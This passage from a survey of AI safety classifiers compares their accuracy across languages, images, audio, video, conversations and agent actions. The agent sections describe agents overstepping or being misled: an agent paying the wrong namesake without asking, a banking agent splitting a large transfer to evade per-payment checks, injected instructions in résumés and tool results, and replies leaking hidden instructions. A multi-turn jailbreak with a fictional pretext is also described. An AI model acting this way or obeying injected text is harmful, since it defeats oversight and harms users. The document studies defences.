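When a filter uses the same threshold for English and another language, speakers of the other language get about 13 times as many false alarms as English speakers. Raising the threshold for that language to 1 removes most of these false alarms. But it can't bring the rates of both false alarms and missed harmful text down to the English level, because the filter is worse at separating safe text from harmful text in that language.

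HaloGuard 1.0's smaller model flags 68.5% of safe requests in Hindi and 62.7% in Thai, compared with 22.1% in English. It also misses more harmful requests in Hindi and Thai than in English. The report labels these two groups "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but its averages add up only if the groups contain Hindi and Thai alone. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the model would miss more harmful requests.

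The developers attribute the poor results to a low share of harmful training examples, 28.7% for Indic languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones. Their own data casts doubt on this, because the share for Chinese, Japanese and Korean is even lower, at 25.4%, and the filter does much better in those languages. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly was trained on different data and is also weakest in Hindi and Thai. Both filters are based on small Qwen3.5 models, which may handle Hindi and Thai poorly. Faulty translations in the test are another possible cause.

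#### Perspective API and German

Google's Perspective API, an older tool that many platforms have used, also gives higher scores to one language. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that it rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. The researchers first compared tweets from German-speaking countries with tweets from the rest of the European Union. The difference could mean that German speakers write ruder tweets, so the researchers also scored Wikipedia summaries, which are rarely abusive in any language.

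The researchers couldn't match the summaries by subject across all the languages they sampled, so differences in topic may explain part of the gap. They scored the texts in 2022 and 2023, and Google may have changed the tool since. Still, a platform that removed every post above the same score in every language would probably have deleted more harmless posts in German than in other languages.

### Arabic answers and Arabic dialects

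Arabic speakers use Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing and regional dialects in everyday conversation. Filter tests mostly use the standard form. SalamahBench contains 8,270 harmful prompts, each in Modern Standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic. A language model wrote the dialect versions, and native speakers checked a sample of 120 Egyptian ones.

Abdelnasser and colleagues gave the prompts to three Arabic language models and had people label 1,440 of the answers. They then compared the outputs of three filters with those labels.

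| Filter | Accuracy | Harmful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict mode | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen 7B | 59.0% | 6.7% |
| Calling every answer safe | 57.6% | 0% |

PolyGuard's training and test data include Arabic, but here it was barely more accurate than a filter that never flags anything. A majority vote of the three filters caught only 28.5% of harmful answers, because the two weaker ones could outvote Qwen3Guard.

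Qwen3Guard's 89.0% probably overstates how well it would perform in ordinary use. About half of the labelled answers had been flagged by at least one filter, although Qwen3Guard flagged only 4% to 20% of each model's answers overall. The sample therefore contains relatively few of the harmful answers that all three filters missed.

The study also provides little evidence about how filters handle dialect. The models answered almost entirely in Modern Standard Arabic, whichever dialect the prompt used, with only 22 of the 1,440 answers in a dialect. An input filter has to read prompts written in dialect, and the study didn't measure how well any filter does that.

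Dialect did affect the main models. Qwen3Guard classified 1.4% of the answers from Qwen 3.8, a general-purpose model, as unsafe when the prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic and 3.6% when they were in Moroccan Arabic. PolyGuard classified 1.0% and 0.5% of the same answers as unsafe. A developer who used PolyGuard would therefore have concluded that the model was safer in Moroccan Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

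### Small Polish filters against larger ones

The comparison on real Polish messages mentioned earlier comes from *Bielik Guard* and covers 3,000 randomly chosen prompts. The smaller Bielik Guard filter has 0.1 billion parameters. HerBERT-PL-Guard, a Polish filter of the same size, was trained partly on translated data from PolyGuard and WildGuard. The counts below are calculated from the reported rates.

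| Filter | Flags | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard 0.1B | 206 | 65 | 141 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 |

Bielik Guard, HerBERT-PL-Guard and Qwen3Guard made almost the same number of correct flags, but Qwen3Guard raised 27 times as many false alarms as Bielik Guard. The annotators judged each filter by its own policy, so a broader list of harms doesn't fully explain Qwen3Guard's false alarms.

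However, the filters may have correctly flagged different messages, and the number they missed is unknown because nobody labelled the messages that every filter passed. The developers tested only the smallest Qwen3Guard and left every filter at its default settings, so a larger version or different settings might do better.

Bielik Guard is precise, but it misses many toxic prompts. On a separate set of 520 toxic Polish prompts, nearly all about crime, the smaller version caught 55.7%. An earlier version caught 70.2% but flagged too many harmless messages, so the developers changed its threshold for crime. The smaller version's F1 also fell from 77.5% to 63.8% when the developers altered accents, letters, capitals and spacing in another test set.

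### Languages with little evidence

For most African, South Asian and Southeast Asian languages, operators can find claims about training but few test results. HaloGuard 1.0 was trained on translations into 46 languages, but its published results by language group appear to cover only 16 of them. The other 30 include Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Vietnamese, Tagalog and all seven languages in its African group, among them Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. The developers also had the most trouble with translation in some African languages, so good results in other languages are weak evidence of how well the filter works in these.

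*UbuntuGuard* (2026) introduces a benchmark of culturally grounded policies for African languages. Policies suit such a benchmark because local experts can define the harms themselves instead of translating an American list.

Mixed-language text is another gap. Many people combine Hindi with English ("Hinglish") or Tagalog with English ("Taglish") in one message, often in Latin letters. HaloGuard's translators had to write Hindi in its own script, and every training example is in a single language, so its developers say the filter covers mixed text only partly. *PolyGuard* reports that adding real conversations to the translated training data made its filter more reliable on several kinds of text, including mixed-language text.

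### One broad filter or many local ones

A single multilingual filter is easier to run than a set of language-specific filters, because the operator maintains one policy and the filter can handle messages that switch languages. With language-specific filters, the operator must first identify the language, which is difficult for short or mixed messages. The rules may also differ between languages. Bielik Guard has five harm categories and leaves out jailbreaks, disinformation and copyright, so an operator that used it only for Polish would enforce a narrower policy in Polish than in other languages.

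A shortage of people who can label text and keep each filter up to date is a bigger obstacle to local filters than computing power. Seventeen filters the size of the smaller Bielik Guard would have about 2.1 billion parameters in total, fewer than a single Qwen3Guard-Gen 4B has. Bielik Guard's volunteers submitted more than 25,000 ratings in the first week, but many languages have no such organised community.

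For most operators, a broad filter with separate thresholds for each language is more practical. Where a good filter exists for a particular language, it can recheck the messages that the broad filter flags. In Polish, rechecking with Bielik Guard could remove many of Qwen3Guard's false alarms, but it would also let through any harmful message that Bielik Guard failed to recognise.

An operator can estimate a filter's false-positive rate with little effort, even in a language with no public test. A native speaker can label 300 random live messages and compare the labels with the filter's verdicts. Most live messages are safe, so if the filter wrongly flags 30, its false-positive rate is about 10%, give or take three or four points. Harmful messages that the filter misses are much harder to measure. If 0.5% of messages are harmful, a sample of 300 will contain only one or two on average, so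 the operator also needs harmful examples from people who speak the language.

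## Coverage of images, sound and video

Many products let users send photographs or voice messages, which a text filter can't process. The 2024 inventory included one filter for images and none for sound or video. Developers have since produced several image filters, a multilingual voice classifier and two filters that accept text, images, sound and video.

### How a guard model reads an image

A guard model that accepts images needs a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into tokens. The encoder typically cuts the picture into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers. Squares 16 pixels wide would divide a 1,024 × 1,024 picture into 4,096 squares, although many models merge neighbouring squares to save computation. In the models that *PGuard* describes, visual tokens are in the same sequence as text tokens, so the network combines evidence from both and can produce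 its verdict as it would for text.

The extra tokens from an image take time to process. Singh and colleagues report that Nemotron 3.5 takes 76 milliseconds to check text with an image and about 33 milliseconds to check text against a custom policy. Llama Guard 4 takes 118 and 44 milliseconds, respectively. The two kinds of input came from different test sets, so the image may not explain the whole difference in time between them.

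### When only the pair is harmful

A picture and a message can each be safe alone but unsafe together. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks where the elevator is and attaches a photograph of flames and smoke. Separate filters for text and images would pass both, but an assistant that gave directions to the elevator could put the user in danger. A refusal would be little better, because the user needs a warning and a safe way out.

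To test whether a filter uses both the picture and the request, He and colleagues paired each of two pictures with each of two requests. In one set, the first picture shows a frayed part of a lifting sling and the second shows another part. One request is about lifting a load, and the other is about using the sling in a lesson with no load. Only the picture of the frayed part combined with the lifting request counts as a risk created by the pair. A filter that considers only the picture or only the request must get at least one of the four cases wrong.

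The general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 6.0% at recognising this kind of risk. JudiAct, the filter the team trained from it, scored 52.7%, which is still far from reliable. Both figures are averages of the F1 scores for each label. Random guessing would probably score above 6%, so part of the gain may come from learning how to use the labels.

Many image tests don't reveal this weakness. He et al. cite VLSBench, a test set whose developers found that the wording of a request often gives away what is in the picture. A filter can then choose the right label without using the picture.

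Training data can have a similar gap. For datasets with images, *Shieldstral* describes separate questions about the image, the text and the combination. The combination counts as unsafe if either part is unsafe, so two harmless parts would count as safe together. The filter therefore has little chance to learn that harmless parts can be unsafe in combination, as in the elevator example.

### What each open image filter judges

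Meta designed Llama Guard 3 Vision for conversations about pictures that users upload, and Llama Guard 4 also processes images together with text. Nemotron 3.5, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 2 June, can check a request, one image and the assistant's answer in a single pass. Google's ShieldGemma 2 checks the image alone. LlavaGuard, an academic filter, also focuses on the image and can be used to clean datasets.

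| Filter | Size (billions) | Uploaded images | Generated images | Image and text as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11 | Yes, within a conversation | Less suitable | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | Yes, within a conversation | Less suitable | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 4 | Yes, within a conversation | Less suitable | Yes |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| LlavaGuard | 7 | Yes | Yes | Not its main purpose |
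| Shieldstral | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes, but see the rule above |

An operator can pass a generated picture to any of these filters. The conversation filters are less suitable because a generated picture may come without a conversation. Mistral found that Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 did worse on tests that contain only images, and attributed this to their focus on conversations.

Nemotron wrongly flags about 3% of harmless images on average, but Singh and colleagues found that most of these errors involve scanned documents and forms, which can resemble private information. Operators who handle paperwork are therefore likely to see a higher error rate.

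### Why harmful images are scarce

Harmful images are harder to collect than harmful text. According to *Shieldstral*, public datasets of harmful images are fewer, smaller and narrower than those of text, and a language model can't produce new images as it can new text. Singh and colleagues add that licences may stop developers from sharing pictures of real people or copyrighted works. The legal limits on images of child abuse, described earlier, are stricter.

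NVIDIA had people label images for Nemotron. Singh and colleagues report that 99% of these images are real photographs or text on a plain background. They criticise two older datasets, VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, for relying on artificial images that are often blurry, but they use the same two datasets to measure how well Nemotron detects harmful requests with images. Its average F1 on them is 81%, compared with 68% for the general-purpose model it was built from. These scores are weak evidence of how well it handles real photographs. The training images came from a small number of approved sources, so the filter may do worse on places and kinds of document that those sources rarely show.

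Mistral had 4.5 million training samples with images for Shieldstral, against 45.2 million text samples from public datasets. It stretched a limited supply of harmful images in several ways:

- It added ordinary pictures from datasets made for recognising objects, which gave the filter many safe examples.
- It used a language model to write about 2,000 versions of its questions. About 30% are reversed, such as "Is this image safe from violence?", so the filter can't assume that "yes" means harmful.
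- As with text, it added questions about a neighbouring category, such as a question about weapons for a picture of a fistfight.
- It had another model score how well each question matched its image, then removed poor matches. The cut-off was more lenient for harmful images because they were rare.

This method creates new questions and adds safe images, but it doesn't create new harmful images. The questions about images cover 14 subcategories, while Mistral's taxonomy for generated text has 73 detailed categories. Shieldstral may therefore be less adaptable with images than with text.

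### What the image scores show

Shieldstral has an average F1 of 83.8% on three image test sets. The next best filter in Mistral's comparison, from *OmniGuard* (2025), scores 77.6%. It has 7 billion parameters and accepts text, images, sound and video.

All three test sets are small and in English. LlavaGuard's has 720 items, VLGuard has 1,000 and UnsafeBench has 2,037. Shieldstral leads on VLGuard and UnsafeBench, while LlavaGuard leads on its own set with 81.4%. Mistral used only part of the LlavaGuard set because some images were no longer available. UnsafeBench and the LlavaGuard set test images on their own, so the average is a weak measure of harm that depends on the accompanying request.

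*GuardReasoner-Omni* reports that the larger version of its filter averages 92.4% on five image test sets, compared with 76.1% for GuardReasoner-VL, an earlier filter from the same line of work. However, four of the five sets come from sources that also supplied training data for the new filter. Mo and colleagues found that filters trained on text did much worse on data from new sources, and the same could happen with GuardReasoner-Omni.

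Averages also hide large differences in the kind of harm a filter detects. *PGuard* compares filters on eight sets of requests with images, including these three:

| Test set | Where the harm appears | Llama Guard 4 | LlavaGuard 7B | PGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Words drawn inside the picture | 77.9% | 22.4% | 85.7% |
| UnsafeBench | The picture itself | 32.6% | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| VLSBench | The picture, with little help from the request | 12.9% | 64.1% | 76.3% |
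| Average of all eight sets | | 47.4% | 43.6% | 74.1% |

Llama Guard 4 and LlavaGuard have similar average scores but opposite strengths. Llama Guard 4 does well when a picture contains harmful words and badly when it must recognise what the picture shows. It might suit an operator worried about screenshots of text, while LlavaGuard would be better for a photo-sharing service. PGuard's developers chose its thresholds on separate validation data but used default settings for the other two, which may have widened PGuard's lead.

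Most of these tests cover what the user sends. Singh and colleagues point out that few public test sets have safety labels for answers to questions about images. *PGuard* uses two such sets. Llama Guard 4 averages 50.5% on them, and the best version of PGuard averages 79.8%. Operators who want to check a visual assistant's answers therefore have much less evidence to guide them.

### Checkers shipped with image generators

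Some open image generators come with a small checker that examines each finished picture. The best-known is the one released with Stable Diffusion in 2022. It converts the picture into a list of numbers and compares that list with stored lists for unwanted concepts, most of them sexual. If the picture's list is too close to a stored one, the software replaces the picture with a black image. Such a checker is quick, but its set of concepts is fixed, so it can't be adapted to an operator's own policy.

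François and colleagues mention a related tool for the AI Horde, a volunteer network that runs open models. It combines CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, with BLIP, which can describe a picture in words. A text filter can then check the description, but it will miss any harmful detail the description leaves out.

François and colleagues give no figures for how well this tool works or how many operators use it. The results from fal and invideo AI described earlier concern a hosted classifier, so they can't show how often people who run a generator at home keep its checker on when they are free to remove it.

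The same kind of checker can examine a generated video frame by frame, but it would then have the problems described below.

### Sound

The simplest way to filter speech is to transcribe it and give the transcript to a text filter. This lets an operator reuse a filter and policy it already has, but it discards everything except the words. *GuardReasoner-Omni* lists hostile tone, urgency and background sounds among the losses. For example, the transcript of "I'll see you after school" is the same whether the speaker is making a friendly plan or a threat.

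Transcription can also add harmful content that wasn't in the audio. François and colleagues cite research in which software had invented violent language and racial remarks in medical transcripts. A text filter would correctly flag such a passage, and the operator might then punish the speaker for words they never said.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* doesn't measure how much accuracy filters lose when they use transcripts instead of audio. Researchers could measure this by running a text filter on transcripts and an audio filter on the original recordings, then comparing their errors on the same clips.

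#### Roblox's voice classifier

The games company Roblox classifies voice recordings directly instead of transcribing them first. *Deploying ML for Voice Safety* (2024) explains that the classification depends on volume and tone as well as words. Roblox released the first open version of its classifier that year, and the table shows how it has developed since. The recall figures are for English, with the threshold set to flag 1% of safe speech.

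| Version | Languages | Training data | Recall in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2024) | 1 | 2,400 hours | 30.9% |
| 2 (2025) | 8 | Not stated | 59.1% |
| 3 (2026) | 30 | About 279,000 hours | 67.9% |

The first two recall figures come from Roblox's *Launching More Languages for Our Open-Source Voice Safety Model* (2025). The third may come from different recordings, so the change from the second figure to the third is less certain than the change from the first to the second. According to Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* (2026), people labelled 29,000 hours of the latest training data and software labelled the rest. Recall is 61% across all 30 languages, weighted by how much users speak each one.

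The classifier's recall varies widely between languages. In its documentation for version 3, Roblox reports 75.2% for Polish and 69.6% for Thai, but 30.2% for Arabic and 29.5% for Czech. Roblox chose a separate threshold for each language to keep the false positive rate at 1%. At that rate, the classifier misses more than twice as much abuse in Czech as in English.

The precision figures, 94.9% for Polish and 68.5% for English, are harder to compare because precision depends on the share of test clips that are abusive. If the false-positive rate is exactly 1% in both languages, about 20% of the Polish clips were abusive, compared with 3% of the English ones. With the English share, precision in Polish would be about 71%.

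An operator outside Roblox should also check what the classifier treats as a violation. Its eight categories include dating and romantic content, which suits a platform with many children but not a dating service. The classifier works best on clips of up to 15 seconds. The loading software discards everything after the first 30 seconds, so the last 90 seconds of a two-minute recording would go unchecked unless the operator split it first.

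Roblox says that abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than 50% in the United States after it introduced voice filtering and began notifying users who broke the rules. This is encouraging, but the figure doesn't separate the effects of the classifier and the notifications. The company's internal system may also differ from the version it shares.

ROOST notes that most open safety models can't process audio, so companies with voice products have had to build their own.

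#### High averages on easy recordings

*GuardReasoner-Omni*, first published in February 2026, describes a filter for text, images, sound and video that was trained on 181,000 samples. The filter generates about 177 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, so it is better suited to stored recordings than to live conversation.

The larger version has an average F1 of 86.0% on five audio test sets of users' requests. Qwen3-Omni, a general-purpose model, also scores above 99% on two of these sets, so they are too easy to distinguish good filters from mediocre ones. On MuTox, a set of toxic speech in many languages, the filter scores only 45.4%, even though its training data included examples from MuTox. An operator of a voice chat would probably learn more from that result than from the average.

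### Video

A filter made for still images can check a video by examining a sample of its frames. For filters that couldn't read video, *GuardReasoner-Omni* took 16 evenly spaced frames and flagged the video if the filter flagged any of them. In a ten-minute video, those frames would be about 38 seconds apart, so a harmful scene lasting five seconds would fall between them about 87% of the time.

Taking more frames reduces this risk but makes false alarms more likely. A filter that wrongly flags 2% of safe frames would flag 28% of safe videos after checking 16 frames from each, if its errors were independent. Frames from the same video often look alike, so the true figure would probably be lower.

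Checking frames separately also loses their order. *GuardReasoner-Omni* gives the example of a video that shows step by step how to assemble a dangerous device. Each frame on its own might show only ordinary parts.

The table compares F1 on three video test sets. The first filter saw separate frames, and the second can process video.

| Test set | GuardReasoner-VL 7B, 16 frames | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B |
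|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 76.1% | 89.9% |
| XD-Violence | 86.3% | 95.9% |
| FVC | 62.7% | 69.1% |

The newer filter trained on examples from UCF-Crime and XD-Violence, which could account for much of its lead, so these gaps don't show how much harmful content frame sampling misses. On another test that combines video with text, the smaller GuardReasoner-VL scored 85.6% using separate frames, and the smaller GuardReasoner-Omni scored 84.5%. A cleaner experiment would give one filter different numbers of frames from the same videos.

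The result on FVC, a set of genuine and debunked videos, is also worse than it looks, since GuardReasoner-Omni classified only 57.4% of the videos correctly. A filter that receives only the video may be unable to determine whether it shows what its uploader claims.

Specialised detectors can match the newer filter on narrow tasks. HolmesVAU, a 2-billion-parameter model that detects unusual events such as fights, also scores 95.9% on XD-Violence. It can't process accompanying text, so it is of little use for judging a request about a video. *GuardReasoner-Omni* doesn't include OmniGuard in its comparison, so operators have no direct test of the two filters that cover all four media.

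### Several media in several languages

Developers usually test how filters handle different media separately from how they handle different languages. Nemotron's training data includes images with text in 12 languages, but Singh and colleagues use different test sets for its image results and its language results. *SingGuard* also reports these results separately. A filter could pass both kinds of test and still fail on a photograph with an Arabic caption.

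At least one large test set combines images with multiple languages. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,440 harmful pairs of images and text in ten languages. In about half, the harm is mainly in the image, and in the rest it is mainly in the text. When an image contained English words, the team redrew them in each language. People corrected about 18% of the final pairs.

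Shi and colleagues used the set to test chat models, not filters. The table shows how often 11 open models gave harmful answers, averaged within each model family.

| Where the harm mainly appears | English and Chinese | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 34.4% | 31.7% |
| Text | 44.1% | 47.9% |

The models were less safe in the other eight languages when the harm was in the text, but slightly safer when it was in the image. Shi and colleagues suggest that the models sometimes misread the image or its words and gave a harmless but irrelevant answer. A filter would not benefit from misreading an image, because it would miss the harm.

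From Qwen2-VL to Qwen3-VL, harmful answers became less common overall, but the gap between the two language groups on text-based harm grew from 2.5 to 11.9 percentage points. The grouping is crude, since it puts German and French with Finnish, so results for a single language may differ.

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach, with 60,480 samples from MM-SafetyBench in 12 languages. It also tests chat models.

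*PGuard* provides a rare test of filters on such material. On Lingua-SafetyBench, PGuard had an F1 of 78.8% and Llama Guard 4 had 50.9%. The published benchmark contains only harmful pairs. If the testers added no safe ones, PGuard caught about 65% of the pairs and Llama Guard 4 about 34%, and a filter that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 100%.

Shi and colleagues have already made material that testers could use to correct this. To measure wrongful refusals, they translated harmless requests from XSTest and a similar set into the same ten languages and generated matching images. Running filters on both the harmful and harmless collections would give a miss rate and a false-positive rate for each language, although only for still images.

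## Conversations, tool use and agents

A filter that handles every language and medium in a product can still miss harm that is spread across several messages. *Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) gives a sample conversation in which a user asks for help with a crime novel, says that the villain must explain how to avoid detection, and then asks for the technical details. The last message doesn't show what the details are about, so a filter needs the earlier messages to understand the question.

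### What a long conversation costs to check

The simplest solution is to give the filter the whole conversation after every exchange. If each message and each answer has 100 tokens, the conversation has 4,000 tokens after 20 exchanges, but the filter has processed 200 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 42,000 because it starts from the beginning each time. A server can avoid much of this repeated work by storing its earlier calculations, but it then needs memory for every open conversation.

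Kim's method keeps only the user's messages and joins them into one text, formatted as a list with hyphens, a numbered list or a short piece of Python code. The hyphen format shortened the average conversation in the main test from 3,231 tokens to 173.

Training also takes fewer tokens. Kim fine-tuned three guard models on 779 conversations, which took 169,153 tokens in compressed form and 15.7 million by the conventional method, or 93 times as many. Nearly half of the larger figure comes from generating the assistant's replies, which a developer with complete conversations wouldn't need to do. Without that step, the conventional method takes about 50 times as many tokens as the compressed one. Part of the remaining difference comes from using one training example per conversation instead of one per turn, which is also possible with full conversations.

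The table shows the share of harmful conversations that each model caught on a set of 2,037, averaged over three training runs.

| Filter | Full conversation | Hyphens | Numbers | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |

Qwen3Guard did much better with hyphens than with the full conversation, but replacing the hyphens with numbers cut its recall by 60 points. A filter that had learned to judge the messages themselves shouldn't depend so much on punctuation. Nemotron's results with hyphens ranged from 42.6% to 90.1% across training runs.

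High recall also means little without a low false-positive rate. Kim measured false positives only for Llama Guard, on a second set of 195 conversations. Llama Guard caught 98% of the attacks in that set and wrongly flagged one or two of the 93 harmless conversations, depending on the layout. Qwen3Guard with hyphens, the best compressed combination, has no published false-positive rate.

Discarding the assistant's replies can also hide what the user is asking for. If a user writes "yes, the second one", only the previous reply shows what the user chose. Kim acknowledges that the replies may also show the main model starting to comply with a harmful request. The method therefore suits input filters, but an operator would still need to check the model's answers.

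### What there is to check in an agent

An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a search engine or an email account, and uses the results to decide what to do next. The 2024 inventory mostly left agents out. An operator still has to check the user's request and the final answer, but an agent adds at least four other points that need checks.

| Point to check | Example of a problem |
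|---|---|
| Retrieved document | A job applicant's résumé contains an instruction to approve the applicant |
| Tool call | The agent sends money to the wrong person |
| Tool result | A tool returns false data or a hidden instruction |
| Whole sequence | Permitted steps add up to something the rules forbid |

The first two examples come from *AgentDoG* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In the second, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. The contact list has three people with that name, and the agent picks a coworker without asking. A chat filter would find nothing harmful in any of the messages.

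François and colleagues illustrate the last row with a banking agent that can view balances, save payment templates and schedule automatic payments. Each ability is harmless by itself and stays within its own limits. Together, they let the agent replace one $30,000 transfer, which the bank would have flagged, with three of $9,999. A filter that checks one payment at a time can't detect this, because the evidence is the combined amount.

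### Three kinds of filter for agents

#### Detectors of hidden instructions

These filters read a document or tool result before it reaches the agent and estimate whether it contains instructions meant for the model. PromptGuard, from the 2024 inventory, is an open example small enough to check every page an agent opens. The main difficulty is that ordinary documents also contain instructions, such as the steps in a manual or a request in an email for a report by Friday. As the NotInject results showed, some filters react to suspicious words even when the text is harmless.

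A hidden instruction does no harm if the agent ignores it. *StepGuard* (2026) therefore describes a filter with separate outputs for whether a source of risk is present and whether the agent behaved unsafely. An operator can use the first output to find suspicious documents and the second to decide whether to stop the agent.

*SafeHarness* (2026) starts from the agent's proposed tool call instead of the document. In doubtful cases, a language model judges whether the user's request or an injected instruction led to the call. If the model finds an injection, the system blocks the call and returns the agent to its last saved state.

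#### Checks on single actions

*ToolSafe* (2026) defines this task as a function of four inputs: the proposed action, the steps so far, the user's request and, where available, the tool's description. The filter gives its verdict before the tool runs, so it can prevent harm as well as report it. In the Zhang Wei example, the history contains three matching contacts and the user didn't specify which one to pay, so a good filter could stop the payment.

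Chat filters are poorly suited to checking agents' actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes everything on a computer. Llama Guard classifies the command as safe or unsafe depending on the surrounding text, although the deletion is irreversible in any context.

#### Judges of whole sequences

*AgentDoG* presents a filter that reads the full record of a task and labels it unsafe if any step was unsafe. This definition fits the mistaken payment better than the banking example, where the steps look unsafe only when considered together. For unsafe records, a second version of the filter names the source of the risk, how the agent failed and the kind of harm.

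The developers generated more than 100,000 training records using about 10,000 tools. For each record, their software chose a source of risk, a type of failure and a type of harm, then planned a task around them. In some records the agent makes the mistake, and in others it notices the problem and handles it safely, so the filter can't do well just by detecting that a risk is present.

The table shows results on ATBench, a set of 500 records, half of them unsafe.

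| Filter | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100% | 6.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 100% | 16.4% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3Guard | 100% | 10.8% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (general-purpose) | 92.7% | 80.8% | 86.3% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 90.5% | 95.6% | 93.0% |

The three chat filters flagged no safe records but missed most of the unsafe ones. They were trained on requests and answers, and few of the unsafe steps in these records look like harmful text.

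AgentDoG's own score is less impressive than it looks, because the same process generated its training data and the test, though with different tools. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports that the original 4-billion-parameter filter's F1 fell to 71.1% on an enlarged ATBench with 1,000 records. Judging by its precision and recall, it wrongly flagged about 61% of safe records, up from 10% on the first set. The main 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG 1.5 wrongly flags about 35%. F1 hides most of this improvement, because it is only three points higher than the original's.

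On the enlarged set, the new version correctly identifies the source of risk in 75.2% of unsafe records but the type of failure in only 27.5%. This is a serious weakness because developers need to know how an agent failed before they can repair it. Both versions process only text, so they can't check an agent that works from screenshots.

### One small filter for several formats

An operator with both a chatbot and an agent might need several of these filters. Pham and colleagues tested whether one small filter, UniGuard, could replace them. They started from the smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen and 1,000 cases from public chat datasets. A language model rewrote each case as a longer conversation, a record of one agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. For example, an attempt to leak private data could appear as a direct request or as a tool call in the middle of a log.

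Training taught the filter the right labels, made its internal representations of different versions of the same case more alike, and corrected its confidence. For example, if the filter was 95% confident about an agent record but gave the right label an average probability of 70% in the other versions of the case, training would lower its confidence. Training penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence, because an operator can send doubtful cases to a person.

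The next table shows F1 on the enlarged ATBench and on two sets that test written policies. The last column gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ATBench, in percentage points.

| Filter | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 0.6B | 9.8% | 4.3% | 56.7% | 49.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.3% | 59.5% | 13.2% | 38.9 |
| AgentDoG 4B | 71.1% | 60.6% | 65.9% | 33.6 |
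| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1% | 87.6% | 72.0% | 45.0 |
| DynaGuard 4B | 60.5% | 59.3% | 75.5% | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.9% | 63.0% | 75.3% | Not available |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.5% | 81.8% | 76.9% | Not available |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 7.9 |

UniGuard wasn't the best filter on any of the three sets, but it avoided the very low scores that more specialised filters got on some of them. PolicyGuard, for instance, was the best filter on one policy set but nearly useless on agent records. On ordinary chat tests, UniGuard's scores stayed within about one point of the original filter's.

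The gain of almost 57 points on ATBench should be interpreted with caution. About half of the records are unsafe, so a filter that flagged every record would also have an F1 of 66.4%. GPT-5.2's score here is almost the same, but *AgentDoG 1.5* reports 71.8% for it on the same benchmark, perhaps because the instructions were different.

The confidence scores are the stronger result. UniGuard's scores were high enough for it to classify 73% of the ATBench records without human review. A version without the confidence training could classify only 34%, although it was more accurate on those. An operator with few reviewers might accept some extra errors to have 27% of the records to review instead of 66%. However, all the new training material is synthetic, and Pham and colleagues don't claim that the filter will work with unfamiliar tools or new kinds of harm.

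### When to interrupt an agent

Checking every action can make an agent tiresome to use. If a filter wrongly flags 2% of safe actions and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 64% of harmless tasks that take 50 actions. If only three of those actions send, buy or delete something, and the filter checks only those three, it will interrupt 6% of the tasks.

*AgentDoG 1.5* describes a system that checks the whole record of a run once, just before the agent's final reply. Its developers chose this point because some tasks need hundreds of tool calls and agent software differs in where it allows a filter to run. In one test, 109 of 260 runs ended with a reply that revealed hidden instructions or other internal information. The 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG filter cut this to 70, while Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard stopped none. On another set of 35 cases, Llama Guard did slightly better,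 leaving 14 harmful replies to AgentDoG's 15. The tests measured harmful replies and speed, but not how often the filters blocked harmless replies.

The filter writes an analysis before its verdict, and at the reported speed it takes about 8 to 11 seconds to finish. Running it after each of 50 tool calls would add roughly seven to nine minutes to a task. The developers consider the delay practical, partly because the filter produces its first token in under a second, but that token only starts the analysis.

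A check just before the final reply can't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file. The developers tested only cases in which the reply itself caused the harm, and they recommend adding permissions, human approval for risky actions and checks on selected tool calls.

Each added safeguard makes an agent safer but less able to work unattended. François and colleagues compare agents from early 2025 whose developers made this trade-off differently. Convergence's Proxy had no defences. Anthropic added a classifier for injected instructions to its computer-use model. OpenAI's Operator also asked users to approve actions such as sending email, and required them to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as banks.

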